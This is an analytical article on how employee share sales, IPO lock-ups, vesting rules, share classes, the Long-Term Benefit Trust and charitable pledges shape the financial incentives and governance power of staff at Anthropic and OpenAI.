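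### How much freedom the cash buys

The limit on how much each person can sell largely determines how financially independent a sale can make them. If tax takes 45 per cent, an employee who sold the maximum of $2 million in Anthropic's 2025 buyback would keep $1.1 million, enough to cover living costs of $200,000 a year for five and a half years. An OpenAI employee who sold $10 million to SoftBank would keep $5.5 million, enough for 27 years even without investing it. Both could afford to quit in protest, but the Anthropic employee would be more likely to need another job eventually.

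Neither company has published figures on how many people left after each sale. Several OpenAI employees moved to Meta in 2025, among them Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. They left before the October sale, so its proceeds can't have prompted the move, although money from earlier sales might have. Those with two years' service could also expect to sell in October despite having left.

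### Why Anthropic's staff kept so many shares

In Anthropic's April 2026 sale, investors were ready to buy more shares than holders chose to sell. Employees keep their vested shares after they resign, so holding on to them isn't necessarily a sign of devotion to the company. Someone who plans to leave next month may keep her shares, and someone who would never leave may sell to buy a house.

The simplest explanation is that holders expected the price to rise, and they were right. Those who sold received $25.91 a share for about 180 million shares. At the IPO price of $83, those shares would have been worth $14.9 billion, over $10 billion more than the sellers received. An employee who thought Anthropic was careless about safety but likely to triple in value had the same financial reason to wait as one who strongly supported the company.

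Some people also had a tax reason to keep their shares. The United States taxes gains at a lower rate on shares held for more than a year, so anyone who had recently exercised options might have preferred to sell later.

OpenAI's staff also sold less than they could have. CNBC reported that the company had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion in October 2025, but holders sold only $6.6 billion. Some people at OpenAI took this as a vote of confidence, but it was confidence in the share price, and people can expect a company to become more valuable without trusting those who run it.

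Whatever their reasons, employees who could have sold shares in April but didn't had more of their wealth tied to Anthropic's share price for the rest of the year, so they had more to lose from a fight over its leadership.

### Rival offers and what they have to replace

In the summer of 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally made offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple. Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports that Dario Amodei refused to match such offers, saying this would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. By then, Meta had hired at least two people from Anthropic, both former Meta employees.

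Amodei said some of his employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg", and that Meta was trying to buy something that can't be bought, "alignment with the mission". He may be right about some of them, but those who stayed also gained financially. Anthropic's share price rose from $14.10 in September 2025 to $83 fourteen months later, and an employee who foresaw even part of that rise could have turned Meta down for financial reasons. Telling the two explanations apart would require knowing what Meta offered each person and what each expected Anthropic's shares to be worth.

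The venture firm SignalFire found that Anthropic was hiring engineers 2.68 times as fast as it was losing them, compared with 2.18 times at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google. These ratios are a poor measure of loyalty because they depend as much on hiring as on departures. If two companies with 1,000 engineers each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 268 while the other hires 117, their ratios match Anthropic's and Google's, although their staff are equally likely to leave.

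Anthropic's growth has since made its early employees very expensive to poach. Someone who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once it all vests, according to *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* (Weinberg, 2026). If a third of that had yet to vest by the listing, a rival would have had to offer about $22 million just to replace what the employee would lose by leaving.

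### OpenAI's retention awards and vesting changes

OpenAI responded to the competition for staff with one measure that made it harder for people to leave and another that made it easier. The Verge reported that in August 2025 the company gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special awards worth from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. The awards paid out in instalments over two years, so anyone who left early would forfeit the rest.

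OpenAI reduced what new employees would lose by leaving early. It had made them wait a year before any shares vested, but cut the wait to six months in 2025 and abolished it that December, according to the Wall Street Journal. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, told staff that the change would let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before any of their shares vested.

That fear also affects whether a new employee will criticise her managers. Suppose she has a four-year grant worth $6 million, which matches OpenAI's average stock pay of $1.5 million a year. If her shares vest monthly and the company dismisses her after eleven months, she keeps about $1.4 million under the new rule, whereas she would have kept nothing under the one-year rule. OpenAI probably changed the rule to attract recruits, but the change also reduced how much money they risk losing if they dissent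 in their first year.

### When Anthropic's staff may sell

In most IPOs, staff cannot sell shares for three to six months, a restriction called a lock-up. But Anthropic let everyone except its founders sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings from the first trading day, November 19, 2026. The maximum was 316 million shares, according to Financial Express, citing the prospectus. At the IPO price, those shares were worth about $26 billion, more than five times the April sale and nearly twice what staff and investors at both companies had cashed out in the five years to June.

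Staff may sell a further 35 per cent after a results announcement. IBTimes UK, citing the filing, reports that this is the announcement of annual results for 2026, while Mint reports that it is the first quarterly results, early in 2027. These are probably the same announcement, because companies normally publish their fourth-quarter and full-year figures together.

After that, most employees will have to use a preset trading plan, called a 10b5-1 plan after the US insider-trading rule that allows it. The employee sets in advance how many shares she will sell, at what price and on what date. Most public companies require such plans only of top executives and some finance and legal staff, as Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains.

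Anthropic's staff can set up a share-sale plan only during a five-day window around quarterly results. US rules then require a wait of at least 30 days before the first sale, and Anthropic has extended this to 60 days for many employees. Teresa Greenip, a wealth manager who advises some of them, told Business Insider that executives can discuss sensitive financial information more openly with staff who cannot trade on it.

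The founders have to wait longer. They may sell up to 29 per cent of their holdings after the first-quarter results for 2027 or 180 days after the prospectus, whichever comes first. The rest stays locked up until the third-quarter results or for 365 days, whichever ends first. In the spring of 2027, a long-serving employee could therefore have sold nearly half her vested shares while the founders' shares remained locked up.

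Suppose Anthropic dismissed its chief executive in the summer of 2027. Under these rules, an employee who had no plan and had just missed a window would have to wait about three months for the next one and then another 60 days, or about five months in all, before she could sell. Because she could not sell to avoid a fall in the share price, she would have a reason to push for whichever outcome she thought investors preferred.

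An employee who has already scheduled a sale will sell on the chosen date unless the price falls below her minimum. She mostly needs the price to stay above that minimum until then, so she might want both sides to put off the dispute until after the sale.

### One employee's timetable

The case of the hypothetical Anthropic employee who joined in March 2024 with 100,000 options at $1.30 illustrates how long the process takes. Assume that she sells nothing before the listing and then sells as soon as she can, that the percentages apply to her vested options, and that the share price stays at $83. Assume also that Anthropic publishes annual results in mid-February 2027 and first-quarter results in early May.

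| Date | What she can do | Options vested | Options sold | Gain before tax | Gain still unvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 19, 2026 | Sell 10% | 66,667 | 6,667 | $545,000 | $2.72 million |
| Mid-February 2027 | Sell 35% | 72,917 | 25,521 | $2.09 million | $2.21 million |
| Early May 2027 | Set up a trading plan | 79,167 | 0 | $0 | $1.70 million |
| Early July 2027 | Sell the rest of her vested options | 83,333 | 51,146 | $4.18 million | $1.36 million |
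| March 2028 | Sell the last options as they vest under the plan | 100,000 | 16,667 | $1.36 million | $0 |

On the first trading day, in November, the listing does little to help her leave, because the gain she would lose by resigning is five times what she can take in cash. By the following July it helps a great deal, because she has taken out $6.8 million before tax and would lose only a fifth as much by resigning.

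Resigning becomes easier for her each month, even if her opinion of Anthropic never changes. If she left in July 2027, she could have been ready to go for a year, though an outsider might blame the latest quarrel at the company. Her presence in December 2026 is also weak evidence that she supports the leadership, because leaving then would have cost her $2.6 million.

If a colleague who joined in March 2026 has restricted stock units with a one-year wait, she had nothing to sell on the first trading day and would get nothing if she left before March 2027.

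### What happened to inventors after earlier listings

Shai Bernstein's *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the best-known study of departures after IPOs, takes US companies that filed for an IPO between 1985 and 2003 and compares those that completed it with those that withdrew and stayed private. A simple comparison of public and private companies would be misleading, because companies tend to list at a particular stage of growth, when people might leave anyway.

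Companies might withdraw their filings because their prospects had worsened, and worse prospects would also affect which inventors left. He therefore used movements of the Nasdaq stock index in the two months after each filing. More companies withdraw when the index falls, for reasons unrelated to their own inventors. This makes the choice between listing and staying private closer to random.

Inventors at companies that went public were about 18 per cent more likely to leave than those at companies that stayed private. Other inventors cited the listed companies' later patents about 40 per cent less often, partly because skilled people had left and partly because those who stayed did less influential work. The listed companies made up for some of these losses by hiring new inventors and buying technology from outside.

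It is less clear that cash caused the departures. Bernstein counted people as leavers if they later patented something at another company, so he would have missed anyone who sold their shares and retired. He also found that inventors were less likely to leave where the chief executive also chaired the board. A chief executive with that much power can more easily ignore pressure for quick profits. If the departures were only about money, it should not matter who chaired the board.

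Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes on most shareholder matters, so Bernstein's evidence suggests that its researchers might have less reason to leave than those at a typical listed company. But few of the employees he studied could have had tens of millions of dollars in shares. If cash frees people to leave, the effect could be much larger at Anthropic than anything in his data.

### Departures since Anthropic's listing

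On the morning of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* Two weeks later, nobody appeared to have published a count of people leaving. TRT Haber's *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner* (2026), which draws on a CNN interview with Andrew Benson of the share marketplace Hill, reported that it was unclear how many staff had sold shares on the first day.

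Benson said that very few people had left Anthropic before the listing because they knew how much leaving would cost them. His company tracks private shares, so he is well placed to know what the shares were worth, but he offered no survey of staff to support his opinion about their motives. Turnover would also have been low if people had stayed because they liked the work.

Hill estimates that about 5,100 Anthropic employees, or 96 per cent, hold more than $1 million in shares. Sacra earlier estimated that about 2,800 current and former employees have at least $1 million vested. If both estimates are roughly right and Hill counted unvested shares, at least 2,300 employees must stay at Anthropic for $1 million of their shares to vest, which gives them the strongest financial reason to put off leaving.

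The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). Fast hiring alone would produce a figure this low, so it doesn't show that people keep leaving. Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026. If growth was steady, headcount doubled in a little over eight months, and half the staff would have joined in that time even if nobody had left.

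If most new grants have a one-year wait, more than half of the staff had no vested shares on the first trading day, which makes a sudden exodus unlikely. The several hundred people who joined before 2025 could most easily afford to leave, and losing them would do damage far out of proportion to their number. Amodei has reportedly worried that large financial incentives could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*.

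Selling shares does not mean that someone is about to leave. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, sold 830,000 shares for $75.2 million on November 27, according to a regulatory filing reported in MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) CFO Krishna Rao Sells 830,000 Shares of Company Stock*. MarketBeat calls this 29 per cent of his stake, but that figure evidently excludes most of his options. The sale gave him enough money never to work again, but he still had a very large financial reason to stay. Under the schedule in the prospectus, he had about 5 million options left to earn, with a paper gain of roughly $400 million at the IPO price.

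### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI's employees are still waiting for a public market. The company filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but within weeks it was leaning towards a delay until 2027. Altman wanted a valuation of $1 trillion and called anything lower a "nonstarter", according to The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report. Advisers also worried about the fall in SpaceX's shares after its listing.

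In September Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). When pressed, he said, "I would say not 2026," and mentioned the work that safety and alignment would require (Business Today, 2026, *2026 public debut*). Safety concerns may have settled the decision to wait, but they can't fully explain it, because in June OpenAI was already inclined to wait over the price.

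OpenAI expected by December 1 to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it hoped.

The new target is still nearly 50% higher than the $852 billion valuation at which staff sold in August, so those who kept their shares may still do better. Walter (2026) notes in *OpenAI-Aktie* that some observers took the August buyback as a sign that no listing was close. Until the company lists, employees thinking of resigning have to guess whether it will still invite them to the next sale after they leave.

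## What formal power do employee shares give over who controls a lab?

Employee shares give staff at OpenAI and Anthropic almost no formal power over who runs either company. An ordinary share combines a claim on money with a vote on who sits on the board, but both labs have separated the two. At OpenAI, a nonprofit appoints every director. At Anthropic, trustees choose most of the directors, and the seven founders can outvote all other shareholders in electing the rest. The possible exception is a special class of Anthropic share that gives employees votes on a few matters, perhaps including the trustees' own powers.

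### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in March 2019, it limited how much investors and staff could receive. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors. Any profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit.

OpenAI also capped staff returns, and holders of its profit participation units had no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold financial stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts to investors and staff.

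OpenAI abolished the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation and gave everyone ordinary stock. In May, Altman had argued that a cap made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate advanced AI, but not once there were several strong competitors. Investors also wanted the cap removed. SoftBank had agreed to lead a $40 billion investment, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. Staff who never expected to reach their caps still had a financial reason to favour the change, because OpenAI's growth depended on that money.

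How much holders gained from the change depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have limited investors and staff to $300 billion in total (an invented figure), and that the nonprofit keeps the 26 per cent of the company it owned after the restructuring.

| Total the company ever pays out | Investors and staff, with the cap | Investors and staff, without it | Nonprofit, with the cap | Nonprofit, without it |
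|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $300 billion | $222 billion | $0 | $78 billion |
| $405 billion | $300 billion | $300 billion | $105 billion | $105 billion |
| $1 trillion | $300 billion | $740 billion | $700 billion | $260 billion |

In this example, investors and staff do worse without the cap if OpenAI is moderately successful and far better if it is enormously successful. They now gain from every rise beyond $300 billion, whereas the cap would have left them no financial reason to take risks for that growth. The nonprofit can recover some of what it gave up, because it will receive more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after fifteen years.

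### Who elects OpenAI's board

When OpenAI restructured, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors shared the remaining 47 per cent. Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can replace them at any time. The other shareholders, who own 74 per cent of the company, elect no directors, so employees' shares give them no say over the board, however much stock they hold.

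The Foundation's directors have a duty to the mission, but the Foundation has a financial interest of its own, because it can spend more on charity when its shares are worth more. At first, nearly all of its directors also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change, because they oversee charities in those states. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, agreed on several conditions:

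- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A committee of the nonprofit can order safety measures, including stopping a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- The committee's chair may attend meetings of the company's board but may not be a member of it.
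- Within a year, the nonprofit must have at least two directors, including that chair, who do not sit on the company's board.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also secured commitments on safety and the use of charitable assets, along with a promise that OpenAI would stay in the state.

The condition on safety decisions goes further than the law, which ordinarily requires a public benefit corporation to balance different interests. If OpenAI's directors stopped a release because they thought the model was dangerous, employees could not object that the directors had ignored the share price, since Jennings' terms require them to ignore it. But employees could still resign, and the directors could still worry about that when making the decision.

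### The former employees' case against the restructuring

In December 2024, OpenAI had proposed a bigger change, under which the nonprofit would have kept a large shareholding but lost control of the company. In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo, asked to file a brief in *Musk v. OpenAI*. They argued that the nonprofit's control was essential to its mission, and that OpenAI had used its structure to recruit staff.

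OpenAI replied that the nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. It said it was only turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, like Anthropic, where some of the former employees now worked. This did not really answer them, because a nonprofit can survive, own valuable shares and give generously to hospitals without being able to stop an unsafe release.

Later that month, a group of former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers made a broader argument in "Not for Private Gain", an open letter to the two attorneys general. They said no price could compensate the nonprofit for losing control, because its purpose was to ensure that advanced AI benefits humanity, not to raise money. They also objected to removing the profit cap, and argued that a need to attract investors did not justify giving up safeguards against investor pressure. OpenAI said the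 plan would strengthen the nonprofit as the business grew.

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and credited discussions with the attorneys general and civic leaders. It did not give way on the cap. The former employees may have contributed to the decision, but both attorneys general were already examining the plan. Any influence the former employees had came from what they knew and from the attorneys general's power over charities, and they would have had just as much without owning any stock. Those who still held units may have been arguing against their own financial interest, since investors wanted the restructuring.

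Musk lost the 2026 trial, which left the new structure in place. OpenAI's lawyers had argued that he sued too late, so the verdict doesn't settle whether the company kept its promises to donors or staff.

### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic has divided financial and voting rights among five classes of shares. Lichtenberg (2026) uses the prospectus to explain most of these classes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

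| Class | Main holders | Claim on money | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, and staff who have received their shares | Yes | 49.9% in total on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
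| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes most directors |

Unexercised options and restricted stock units give employees no vote. The hypothetical employee who sold 6,667 options on the first trading day had 60,000 vested options left. If she exercised them all and kept the Class A shares, they would be worth nearly $5 million at the IPO price and make up about four millionths of the company's shares.

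The founders have a much larger share of the votes than of the equity. Financial Express lists their Class A holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of Anthropic, so the founders own roughly 10 per cent. Their single Class F share also gives them 50.1 per cent of the general votes. The figures imply that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns about 1.5 per cent, somewhat less than the 2 per cent given before the filing in The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

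The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reports that Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the listing. Investors now accept such arrangements much more often. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, who found that 41 per cent of US companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10 per cent over the previous 45 years. Shares in technology companies with several classes also beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years. The most promising companies can most easily insist on founder control, so these higher returns are weak evidence that founder control helped. Still, they give employees little reason to think that having no real vote will cost them money.

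### How the founders vote, and when employees could matter

The seven founders belong to Founder LLC, the company that holds the Class F share, and each has one vote on how to use the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can control Founder LLC's vote, but according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, some decisions need more than a simple majority. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and is often called a co-founder, is not a member of Founder LLC, so even a very early employee can have no say in this.

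Employees' Class A votes could matter if the founders disagreed. When the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes, provided enough shares are voted. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a candidate for the board. Employees cast 15 per cent of the Class A votes, and the other holders cast 48 per cent for the candidate and 37 per cent against. If the employees all oppose her, she loses the Class A vote by 52 per cent to 48. The Class F votes divide the same way, so she is not elected.

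If the founders had agreed to support her, she would have won with about 74 per cent of all votes (the founders' 50.1 per cent plus 48 per cent of the remaining 49.9), and the employees' votes would not have changed the result. Employees decide the outcome only when the founders are divided, other shareholders are closely split and employees vote together.

The founders' control could last for decades. It begins to end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Libnanews reports that Anthropic then waits another 450 days before taking back the share without paying for it, so the whole process takes about a year and a half. Other events can also end the arrangement. If only three founders remained and a simple majority still decided, two people would direct 50.1 per cent of the vote.

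Once the Class F share is gone, Class A holders will elect every director the trust does not choose. But Anthropic will then divide its board into three groups with three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Only about a third of the seats will be up for election each year, so employees and other shareholders who wanted different directors would have to keep winning votes for several years.

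### How the trust could remove a chief executive

The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit notes, and they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They would have to act through the board:

1. The trustees remove some of the directors they have elected, who hold most of the board's seats.
2. They elect replacements who are willing to consider dismissing the chief executive.
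3. The board votes to dismiss him.

The founders could still elect the remaining directors, but these are a minority of the board. No ordinary shareholder vote could reinstate the directors the trustees had removed, so neither the founders' Class F share nor employees' Class A shares would help Amodei.

After Altman's dismissal in 2023, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same could happen there. He told them it could not, according to TIME. The trust did not yet choose most of the board. Now that it does, the trustees could start a very similar dispute, though they might first have to find directors prepared to carry it through. This extra step would give everyone time to negotiate, but also give management time to rally the staff.

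The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. thezvi thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Many of Anthropic's researchers know more than these trustees about how its models behave.

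### Can founders and employees overrule the trust?

In his commentary on the prospectus, thezvi claims that employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, and that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, employees have a real part in deciding who controls Anthropic.

Other accounts of the filing support only the outline of thezvi's claims. NDTV Profit reports that Class E is for employees other than the founders, has no economic rights and votes on "limited matters", but mentions neither charity nor a power over the trust. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes these matters as "specified protections". Libnanews says the trust's share has its own conditions for amendment but doesn't give them. Both of thezvi's claims are therefore plausible but unconfirmed,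 and how much power the employees would have depends heavily on how large a majority they would need.

Suppose the founders want to take away the trust's power to elect most directors, and they need the employees' approval. The numbers here are invented: 100 early employees have pledged 1 million shares each, and 900 later ones have pledged 20,000 each. If each pledged share counts as one vote and everyone votes, the early group has 100 million votes and the later group has 18 million.

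| Majority of Class E votes needed | Early employees who could approve the change alone | Early employees who could block it alone |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 60 | 59 |
| Two-thirds | 79 | 40 |

Under either threshold, the 900 later employees could not stop the change if all the early employees wanted it. The higher threshold protects the trust mainly by letting a smaller group of early employees block the change.

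Counting pledged shares gives more votes to people who have promised to give money away, but this doesn't necessarily reduce the conflict of interest, because votes depend on how much someone pledges, not how much they keep. An employee who pledges 80 per cent of a $100 million holding would have 80 times as many votes as a colleague who pledges half of a $2 million holding, but would still have $20 million at stake, compared with the colleague's $1 million.

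If the founders need the employees' consent to overrule the trust, Class E might even protect it. The rule that lets the founders overrule the trust with the employees' support may also prevent them from doing so alone. Whether that rule weakens or strengthens the trust depends on who could change the trust's powers before.

### The trust's earlier rules

Under the original design of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Stockholders had this power because the trust was an experiment, and the required majority rose as the trust gained power. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company created the Class T stock after an early funding round, and that the number of directors the trustees could elect would rise with time and with the money raised. Groups of stockholders that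 had held enough stock for long enough could also enforce the trust agreement, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

A 2024 forum post, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, criticised this arrangement. Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trustees could act against stockholders' wishes. Amazon and Google had invested billions, and critics worried that a few large investors might together reach the required majority, in which case the trust would protect the mission only as long as investors allowed it.

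The founders' new share makes that much harder if the trust's protections still depend on a general shareholder vote. Suppose changing the protections took 75 per cent of general votes. The other shareholders together hold only 49.9 per cent, so they could not change them without the founders. The founders would need another 24.9 per cent, or about half of the Class A votes. With an 85 per cent threshold, they would need about 70 per cent of the Class A votes. These thresholds are only examples, and the trust's separate conditions may not use general votes at all.

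If thezvi is right, though, the power to overrule the trust has moved from investors to Anthropic employees. This better protects the trust against a hostile investor, who can buy Class A shares on the stock market but not employees' Class E votes. It protects the trust much less in a dispute with Anthropic's leaders, because they hired the employees who would vote, and those employees work for them.

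### Should employees be able to overrule the trustees?

One argument for an employee check is that trustees can be wrong. Four or five part-time outsiders could misjudge a safety problem, lose interest in the mission or fall under the influence of a government, and neither the public nor the company's customers can vote them out. Employees see the models and the managers every day, and many of them joined because of the mission. Requiring employees' consent to change the trust is also safer than letting the founders change it alone, since the founders would have to persuade hundreds of people who might ask awkward questions or talk to the press.

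Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because people with money at stake might make bad decisions. A passage in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* says the whole point of the trust is to be able to act against "massively incentivized stakeholders". Employees with millions of dollars in shares fit that description. In *What should I say publicly about accountability*, a business ethics professor asks whether founder control will in effect surpass the trust's power after the listing, and argues that Anthropic should keep the trust's full powers. Adding employees' votes to the founders' would make this problem worse if both groups had the same financial interest.

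Their interests would be most closely aligned in the kind of dispute where Anthropic most needs the trust. Suppose the trustees replaced the board's majority because they thought the company was about to release a dangerous model. The shares would probably fall, and the founders would ask employees to help overrule the trustees. An employee with $20 million in shares would lose $4 million if the price fell by 20 per cent. She might well oppose the trustees on the merits, but she would also have a financial reason to oppose them.

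Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure could produce decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Public shareholders must accept this risk and cannot overrule the trust. It is hard to see why employees should have more protection, unless their knowledge of the models improves their judgement enough to outweigh their financial interest.

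The check also seems to work in only one direction. If thezvi's reading is correct, employees can help the founders overrule cautious trustees. Nothing in these accounts of the filing suggests that they can help the trustees restrain the founders, or overrule the trustees on their own if they think the trust has become careless. Staff who wanted more caution than both the founders and the trustees would have to persuade one of the two groups, go to a regulator or threaten to leave.

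On balance, employees are better suited to refusing changes that would weaken the trust than to helping remove it during a dispute. Anthropic could still use their knowledge while reducing their conflict of interest by delaying the vote by, say, six months, so that they did not decide while the share price was falling. It could also hold a secret ballot and give each employee one vote. The 100 early employees in the example would then have 10 per cent of the votes instead of 85 per cent, though most of the other 900 would still own shares.

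## Does a promise to give shares away remove the conflict of interest?

Many of the people with the largest stakes in Anthropic have promised much of their equity to charity, including the seven founders, who have pledged 80 per cent of theirs. About half of the employees take part in a programme that adds company shares to their own gifts, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Such a promise reduces what the donor personally stands to gain from a higher share price. But she still has a reason to care about the price, because her chosen charities will receive less if the shares fall.

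### How Anthropic matches gifts

When Anthropic employees donate vested shares to charity, the company matches them with shares of its own. It gives three shares for each one that longer-serving staff donate. For staff whose offer letters came on or after May 17, 2024, it gives one for one, according to Protos. The older match covered up to half of an employee's equity, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Pre-IPO DAF Transfers*.

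The hypothetical Anthropic employee who joined in March 2024 with 100,000 options would qualify for the better matching ratio. If she gave the maximum of 50,000 shares, Anthropic would add 150,000, more than her entire grant. If a colleague who received an offer three months later gave the same amount, Anthropic would add only 50,000. Pledging may also give an employee extra votes on a few matters, if thezvi reads the prospectus correctly.

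Anthropic told investors that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before September 30, 2026. It has handed over few of them so far. It matched the shares that employees donated in August with about 28 million shares, roughly a twentieth of the reserve.

### Completed gifts and revocable pledges

Much of the staff's giving goes through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. An employee who transfers shares to one usually takes a tax deduction straight away and later recommends which organisations should receive the money. She gives up ownership permanently, so she can't take the shares back if she falls out with Anthropic or needs the money. But she can wait years before recommending a grant, so a completed gift may not yet have helped anyone.

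A pledge to give shares later is less secure than a completed gift. The lock-up keeps many employees from giving away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Until then, they still own the shares they have promised and could change their minds. The match gives them a strong reason to follow through, because the company donates its shares only if they donate theirs.

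The founders' pledges are the largest and probably the easiest to abandon, since no publicly known contract would force them to pay. In February 2026, Longterm Wiki estimated that the founders would transfer $1 billion to $8 billion before the listing, but called this uncertain. At that month's share price, even $8 billion would have been less than a quarter of the value of the shares they had pledged.

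The exact terms of the founders' pledge are also unclear. Press reports often describe it as 80 per cent of their wealth, but according to The Free Press Journal, the figure in the prospectus is 80 per cent of their personal Anthropic equity. Dario and Daniela Amodei sold shares in the April 2026 tender. If the pledge covers only the shares a founder still owns, it would not include the cash from earlier sales.

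People who study philanthropy are fairly optimistic. David Callahan, the editor of Inside Philanthropy, said that very rich people often give little at first, but he expects Anthropic's founders to keep their word eventually. "Because what else are you going to do with all the money?" he asked in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

### What 1,000 donated shares are worth

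When an employee donates shares, the match is also in shares rather than money, so the value of the whole gift rises and falls with the share price.

| Share price | Her gift | Total with a one-for-one match | Total with a three-for-one match |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83 (the IPO price) | $83,000 | $166,000 | $332,000 |
| $41.50 | $41,500 | $83,000 | $166,000 |

If Anthropic's share price halves, charity loses $166,000 under the three-for-one match. If the employee had kept her shares, she would have lost $41,500. The match therefore makes four times as much money depend on Anthropic's success, although all of it goes to charity.

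This dependence ends when the charity or donor-advised fund sells the shares. If it sold them at $83 on the day they arrived, a later fall in the price would not affect the gift. After the sale, the employee has a charitable reason to protect the share price only if she still plans to give more shares.

### Does a donor care less about the share price?

The argument for pledges is that they leave donors with less to lose personally. Financial Express lists 245 million shares for Dario Amodei, which were worth about $20.4 billion at the IPO price. If he gives away 80 per cent of them, he keeps about $4 billion worth, and a 20 per cent fall in the price would cost him about $800 million instead of about $4 billion.

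That is a large reduction, but probably neither loss would change how he lives. Someone with billions probably cares about the share price mainly for other reasons, such as influence, pride, or what the money could do for others. A pledge matters more to an employee with $2 million, for whom donating half might mean giving up a house. But a fall in the price of the shares she kept would also hurt her more, because she would have less to live on.

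The opposing argument is that donors may care more about the share price once they have pledged. Suppose an employee values a dollar spent by her favourite charity at 40 cents in her own pocket. Without a match, she would keep her shares. With the three-for-one match, each dollar she gives sends four dollars to the charity, which she values at $1.60, so she donates.

If the price then halves before the charity sells, her 1,000 shares and the match together lose $166,000. By her own valuation, that is as bad as losing $66,400 herself. If she had kept the shares, she would have lost $41,500. Tax widens the gap, because she would have had to pay tax on her private gain, which makes her loss after tax smaller.

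The same reasoning applies to anyone who donates because she thinks the money will do more good that way. She gives shares away only if she values them more in the charity's hands than in her own, so a fall in their price hurts her more than if she had kept them. On this account, a voluntary pledge never reduces how much the donor cares about the price of the shares she pledged.

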